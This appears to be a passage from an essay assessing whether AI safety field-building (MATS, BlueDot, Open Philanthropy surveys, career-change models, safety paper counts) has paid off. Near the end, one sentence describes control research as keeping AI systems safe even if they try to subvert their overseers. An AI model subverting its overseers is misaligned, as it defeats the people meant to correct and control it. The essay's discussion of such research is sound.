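Kidd also argued that most fellows would have ended up in AI anyway. The typical fellow was a master's or doctoral student in machine learning, computer science, mathematics or physics, and only 10 percent were undergraduates. MATS paid much less than an industry internship and advertised mainly through AI safety channels, which should have put off people who only wanted a job in AI. This is a fair point about the alumni in capabilities work, but the same reasoning applies to the alumni in safety, many of whom might have got there without MATS too. And a fellow who would have gone into machine learning anyway might have joined an ordinary software company if MATS hadn't provided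 the résumé and mentor's reference that help to get a job at Anthropic.

Another objection is that the 8 may be on the wrong side of the ratio, because safety research can make AI systems more useful and so speed up their development. One participant in the 2026 discussion worried about methods that make today's models behave well enough to deploy but will fail on much more capable ones. Such work would help the companies now and leave the hardest problem unsolved. The participant thought it might "be primarily made of backfire", but no longer held the most extreme version of that view. Bergal had made a related point in an earlier comment, that much of the work on training models with human feedback doesn't directly address how to reward systems whose actions have consequences too complicated for people to understand.

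Some spillover from safety research into capabilities wouldn't reverse the result. If every safety researcher also sped up capabilities as much as a typical capabilities researcher does, that would cancel a tenth of their value at a neutral ratio of 1 safety researcher to 10 capabilities researchers, and a hundredth at 1 to 100. The objection succeeds if a safety technique turns out to be a commercial breakthrough, or if most of the research is useless against the dangers it is meant to prevent, and we can't tell from job counts whether either is true.

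### Did concern about AI risk create the frontier labs?

A commenter on Bergal's essay made the broadest version of the charge, which goes beyond fellowships. The commenter wrote that efforts to draw people into work on existential risk, loosely construed, had led to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. If those companies were counted, the commenter thought, field-building had probably done much more harm than good so far, but it wasn't clear that they should be.

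Bergal replied that anyone who blames field-building for the labs should also credit it with the wider movement to prevent catastrophes. She guesses that the world would be worse off without that movement. She thinks any delay to the labs would not have given society much useful extra time, and people would have faced the risks "more blindly". She also expects any further acceleration to be much smaller than in the past, because so much money and interest flow into AI for other reasons.

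Her point about the future is stronger than her judgment about the past. The AI industry is now so large that a few dozen more recruits can't have the effect that a few founders had when almost nobody was trying to build general AI. Her judgment about the past depends on what would have happened otherwise, which nobody can observe. Even if she is right about the past, only Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021, was founded late enough for several years of Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk to have played a part. DeepMind was founded in 2010, five years before the first of those grants, and OpenAI in 2015, the year they began.

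Like Bergal, Oliver Habryka, who runs the LessWrong forum, argues that costs and benefits should be counted equally broadly, but he is less confident in his conclusion. He finds it plausible, though not obvious, that field-building has been strongly harmful if the labs count against it. He would rather not judge field-building as a whole, because he expects some kinds to be very good and others very bad. His best short test of a program is where its graduates end up. He is wary of programs that send people to places that reward building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and favors those whose graduates have reason to help others understand what is happening.

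Habryka's test would sort people differently from MATS's ratio. A safety researcher at Anthropic counts among the 8, but works for a company that has to keep building stronger models to compete. A Horizon fellow on a congressional committee could fall on either side, depending on whether the job rewards informing legislators or gaining influence over them. Habryka stressed that the test only roughly summarized his views, and he did not name the programs he thinks are harmful. Clay has offered to go back to his data on the frontier labs. A breakdown by company and role would show how many of his 647 people the test would reclassify.

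## Did the field-building pay off?

In autumn 2020, Open Philanthropy sent 242 people a questionnaire about how much various programs had contributed to their careers, which job counts cannot show. Of these, 217 completed it, many taking about three hours. Open Philanthropy's advisers had chosen people whose careers they expected to do a lot of good, mostly in AI risk, biosecurity and the effective altruism community. Some of the advisers worked at organizations that the survey asked about.

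Before the survey, the team thought it plausible that a few community-building efforts had more than 100 times the effect of the rest. Eli Rose reports in *Introduction & Takeaways* that the results changed the team's mind, because respondents spread the credit much more evenly. Among the 34 organizations, authors and groups scored, the highest got about 40 times as many points as the lowest, and none got more than 10 percent of the total. That is a reason to fund several kinds of program instead of looking for one that outdoes all the others. The scores don't account for what each program cost, so they don't show which was most cost-effective. Most of the influences also dated from 2015 to 2018, before MATS or BlueDot existed.

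Open Philanthropy's ranking varied a good deal with the wording of the questions. It came first or second when respondents rated items on a list, but thirteenth or fifteenth when they described their influences in their own words. Open Philanthropy advised readers to mostly ignore the high ranking, because respondents might have been crediting it for groups it funded, and because it could see who had given each answer.

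### The 2023 survey

The most cited figure comes from a similar survey in 2023 and has the advantage of being unprompted. Open Philanthropy asked 329 people to name the four things that had most influenced their careers, and 60 percent named at least one program or organization that the capacity-building team was funding. University groups came first, at 25 percent, followed by 80,000 Hours (20 percent) and effective altruism conferences (12 percent). Another 11 percent named the writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first people to warn about AI risk, and only six people (2 percent) named MATS.

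MATS probably scored so low because it was new. It began in late 2021, and the survey mainly captured influences from 2020 to 2022. Fewer than 160 people had gone through its first four programs by the end of summer 2023, while 80,000 Hours and the older university groups had been reaching students for years. Respondents to the 2020 survey often took two to four years after first hearing of effective altruism to become involved enough for an adviser to recommend them, and many MATS alumni would not have reached that point by 2023. Readers can therefore infer little from this result about how good MATS is, or from the 60 percent figure about which programs matter now.

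Asya Bergal's 2026 essay *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges other problems with the 60 percent figure. The team found respondents ad hoc, partly through organizations that do capacity-building, and the respondents knew which funder was asking. Someone suggested by a student group organizer is more likely than most to think that student groups matter.

A bigger problem is that both surveys' respondents were chosen because they were already doing promising work or seemed likely to. Rose says the 2020 results capture very little about people who started down this path and left it, or who might have started but never did. If a university group put off ten students for every one it recruited, the survey would show only the recruit's favorable response. There were hints that some people who stayed had also been put off. Organizations and writing associated with the rationalist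 community around LessWrong drew negative responses more often than others, though some of them also scored well overall.

People can also name an influence they didn't need. In 2020, Open Philanthropy told respondents not to worry about replaceability while listing their influences, because it would ask about that later, and its published rankings come from the lists and ratings. Two of Bergal's interviewees could both truthfully have put "university group" in their top four, though they describe effects of very different sizes. Catherine Brewer guesses that having people at Oxford who were already thinking about AI safety made her take it seriously about six months sooner. Adam Kaufman, who works at Redwood Research, believes that a conversation in a hot tub at a student group's retreat was probably necessary for getting his current job.

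### Bergal's multiplier argument

Bergal thinks the surveys and interviews show that it is feasible to change people's careers, and that even fairly easy programs often make a substantial difference. This is the more doubtful part of her case, because careers might depend on too many accidents for any program to influence them reliably.

The surveys show only that people who ended up in the field often passed through these programs and remember them as important. Measuring how reliably a program changes careers also requires counting the participants whose careers it didn't change. BlueDot's study of its 2022 course, which found a low cost per apparent career change, is closer to the evidence Bergal needs because BlueDot tried to trace everyone who took part.

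Her claim that recruiting an equally talented friend can nearly double a person's impact also depends on what the friend would have done otherwise. Suppose a researcher with 20 working years left spends one of them recruiting a friend, who then does 20 years of AI safety work. If the friend would never have joined otherwise, the pair contribute 39 years instead of 20. If the friend would have joined six months later anyway, the field loses a year of the researcher's work and gains half a year of the friend's.

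Programs have an advantage here because they reach many people at once. Ten people who run a fellowship for 120 fellows a year would break even by bringing each fellow into the field one month sooner, assuming that fellows and staff are equally good at safety work. Stipends, mentors' time and displaced job candidates would raise that threshold, perhaps several times over. Still, a program can be worthwhile even if most participants would have entered the field eventually, provided that it speeds them up by enough.

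The other premise is that the recruiters weren't needed more elsewhere. Bergal says she has no rigorous way to compare capacity-building with direct work, but her intuition is that many of the marginal hires at organizations such as Apollo, METR, GovAI and Anthropic's safety teams could found or help lead a capacity-building organization, and would do more good there. When she joined Open Philanthropy in 2021, she split her time between technical safety grants and capacity-building. She moved to capacity-building because she thought that team was several times as effective, perhaps ten times. She now considers the opportunities in technical safety significantly better than they were then, so her own comparison has shifted.

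Bergal supports the essay with endorsements she gathered from people outside capacity-building. Two are from colleagues at Coefficient Giving and two are from Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds. Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist, agrees that people undervalue this work, but wants more of it done by people who also do research.

The most informative endorsement of MATS is from Buck Shlegeris, Redwood's chief executive, because his organization took a different approach. He told Bergal that MATS and Redwood represented two philosophies about how to get more technical safety research done, and that MATS "looks at the very least competitive". He said it had helped produce a huge amount of research that he was glad existed, and that a rule of thumb that would have kept people from joining it early had turned out badly. Shlegeris isn't a neutral judge, since Redwood has recruited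 through MATS, but he had little reason to flatter a rival approach. He was more cautious about Bergal's main claim, saying he didn't know how many of the marginal hires could do what she described, only that those who could should strongly consider it.

### Will new recruits arrive too late?

Past results may be a poor guide if AI systems soon do most of the research. One commenter on Bergal's essay guessed that half of the people who start in AI safety in the next year will always be worse at research than the best AI systems. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts around 2028, and already favored putting less effort into the earliest stages of the talent pipeline.

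One commenter replied that they had often seen people, including some university students, go from first getting involved to doing useful work in less than a year. They thought short timelines mainly weaken the case for programs aimed at high schools. Another thought newcomers don't need five years of research experience, especially when AI models can fill gaps in their knowledge. The original commenter accepted that point but still expected newcomers to need some minimum knowledge, because a person who knows too little about AI safety to direct a team of AI agents well could lose that job to another agent.

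The commenters disagreed more deeply about where the benefit comes from. One wrote that people in AI safety have very little of their impact through research. In this commenter's view, most of it comes from helping people understand what is happening with AI and what might reduce the danger, and some from building tools that help countries or companies coordinate. The original commenter replied that newcomers who can't contribute to research will struggle to attract mentors and collaborators, but conceded that this objection applies much less to policy and communications.

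The objection is therefore more a reason to change what the programs teach than to stop funding them. It also doesn't apply to the money already spent, since someone recruited in 2018 has had years to contribute. But if the reply is right, many of the usual measures of success are poor. A researcher who publishes nothing of note but explains AI risk well to a minister might be more valuable than several with good publications, and neither a placement rate nor a list of papers would show this.

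One commenter expected large donations from people who have become rich through Anthropic, which would leave AI safety short of good people and projects rather than money. Capacity-building would then be worth more, but only if it can produce capable people before the money arrives or soon after.

### The cost to people who try and fail

Most of these arguments are based on the number of people who enter the field. Another commenter had met dozens of people who seemed to feel pressure to work on AI regardless of their skills, and saw no reason why someone with ten years' experience of feeding the homeless should switch. Someone replied that AI safety also needs managers, recruiters and communicators, and mentioned two public health doctors who now do exceptional work on AI risk. Such moves can be hard. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, averaging 15 years' professional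 experience, who called entering the field the most complicated career change they had attempted.

In *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone*, Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, explains how such advice can be good for the field but bad for many who follow it. In his example, Alice, a software engineer in her mid-thirties who donates about a tenth of her income, takes six months off to apply for AI safety jobs. If she fails, she has used up $25,000 that she could have donated.

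MacKinlay's rule is that the attempt is worthwhile if the chance of success times the value of success exceeds the cost of searching. Suppose Alice can make 12 applications in the six months, so each costs her about $2,100. Suppose also that a new job would do $100,000 worth of good while she held it and cost her $40,000 in lost pay, for a net gain of $60,000. She breaks even if each application has a 3.5 percent chance of success. At those odds, 12 applications give her only about a one-in-three chance of an offer, so searching can be reasonable even though she probably won't get one.

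The calculation looks worse if Alice counts only the difference she makes. If the employer's second choice would have done four-fifths as much good, hiring Alice adds $20,000 worth of good instead of $100,000. She would then be $20,000 worse off on balance even if she were certain to get the job, so the search would not be worthwhile.

How much the field gains from more applicants depends on how much candidates differ in quality. If the good ones are much alike, one more applicant barely improves who gets hired, and the field loses whatever that person would have donated. But if a few people are many times better than the rest, it can be worth having many people try so that employers find those few. In that case the advice to apply is sound, although most people who follow it will lose time and money. MacKinlay says that nobody has the data to tell which situation AI safety is in. Finding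 out would require both success rates and some measure of how much candidates differ in quality.

His model also assumes that employers always recognize the best candidates. MATS found that applications only modestly predict how mentors later rate fellows, which suggests that employers don't always recognize them. This weakens the case for attracting ever more applicants.

In a revised version, MacKinlay estimates that in one scenario with rare, exceptional candidates, about 11,600 applicants would be best for the field, but more than 178,000 would find it worthwhile to apply. This probably overstates the problem, because he explains the gap by comparing the $18,000 a year that Alice, his example applicant, stops donating with her private cost of $690 for a single application. Over the same period, her private cost is larger than the field's, because she loses income as well as the ability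 to donate. The more convincing danger is that people overestimate their own impact by forgetting that the second-choice candidate could have done the job, which career advisers can correct by pointing it out.

The analysis fits mid-career people who apply for existing jobs. Students have less to lose, and founders can create jobs instead of competing for them. Open Philanthropy's career-transition grants also shift some of the cost from the applicant to the funder. MacKinlay suggests treating the grant decision as information, and advises people who don't get a grant not to quit their jobs.

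### What the research papers show

Published papers provide a check that doesn't depend on people's memories of their own careers. A 2026 project used a language model to classify all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at three leading machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS. The model classified 2,328 of them as AI safety papers. Their share rose from 0.3 percent in 2019 to 8.3 percent in 2026, although the 2026 figure does not yet include NeurIPS. The project received a grant from BlueDot, so even this evidence comes from within the network Open Philanthropy funds.

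A search of the papers' full text found Open Philanthropy credited in 120 safety papers, far more than any other philanthropic funder. The Long-Term Future Fund was second with 10, and the Future of Life Institute had 8. But those 120 papers are only about 5 percent of the total, and the credits include research grants from Open Philanthropy's other teams. The credits also don't show how many authors entered the field because of a course, a student group or a fellowship.

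The figures for MATS are closer to a measure of field-building. MATS is counted as the main organization behind 48 papers, more than any other, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. The counting rules favored MATS, because it could be credited with a paper that only thanked it in the acknowledgments, while a company was credited only if its own researchers led the work. Google DeepMind staff appear on 107 papers in all. Still, 48 papers at highly selective conferences is a substantial output for a training program that began in late 2021, though some of its fellows would have published without it.

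The network's share of the field's papers has fallen even as its output has grown. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers were linked to safety organizations or funders on the count's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose text was available were linked to them, or 16 percent. The 2019 percentage means little with so few papers, but the number of papers without a link clearly grew more, from 4 to 804.

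One explanation is that AI safety became a mainstream research topic after ChatGPT and would have done so without Open Philanthropy. Another is that people it supported developed the early ideas and methods, and the rest of the field took them up. The count can't distinguish between these explanations. It also misses some connections, because it covered only a chosen list of organizations and didn't involve a full search of every acknowledgment. A doctoral student who took a free BlueDot course three years ago, for example, would be unlikely to thank BlueDot in a paper. Tracing what the 804 papers cite would help. If they build heavily on work from funded groups, the 16 percent figure greatly understates Open Philanthropy's influence.

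Conference papers also leave out much of what safety researchers produce. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that the time it takes to write papers deters researchers who expect human-level AI soon, and that many publish their results as reports or blog posts instead. The count includes only nine papers on control, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they are trying to subvert their overseers. Some of the work missing from the count is probably online.

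The people who counted the papers think funders should now concentrate on improving the work of researchers already interested in safety, not only on adding more. Bergal wants more people to go into recruiting and training. Which view is right depends partly on whether the 804 papers deal with the catastrophic risks that Open Philanthropy set out to reduce. A paper on making a chatbot harder to trick can count as safety research without doing much about those risks. If most of the 804 are like that, too few people may still be working on the risks themselves.
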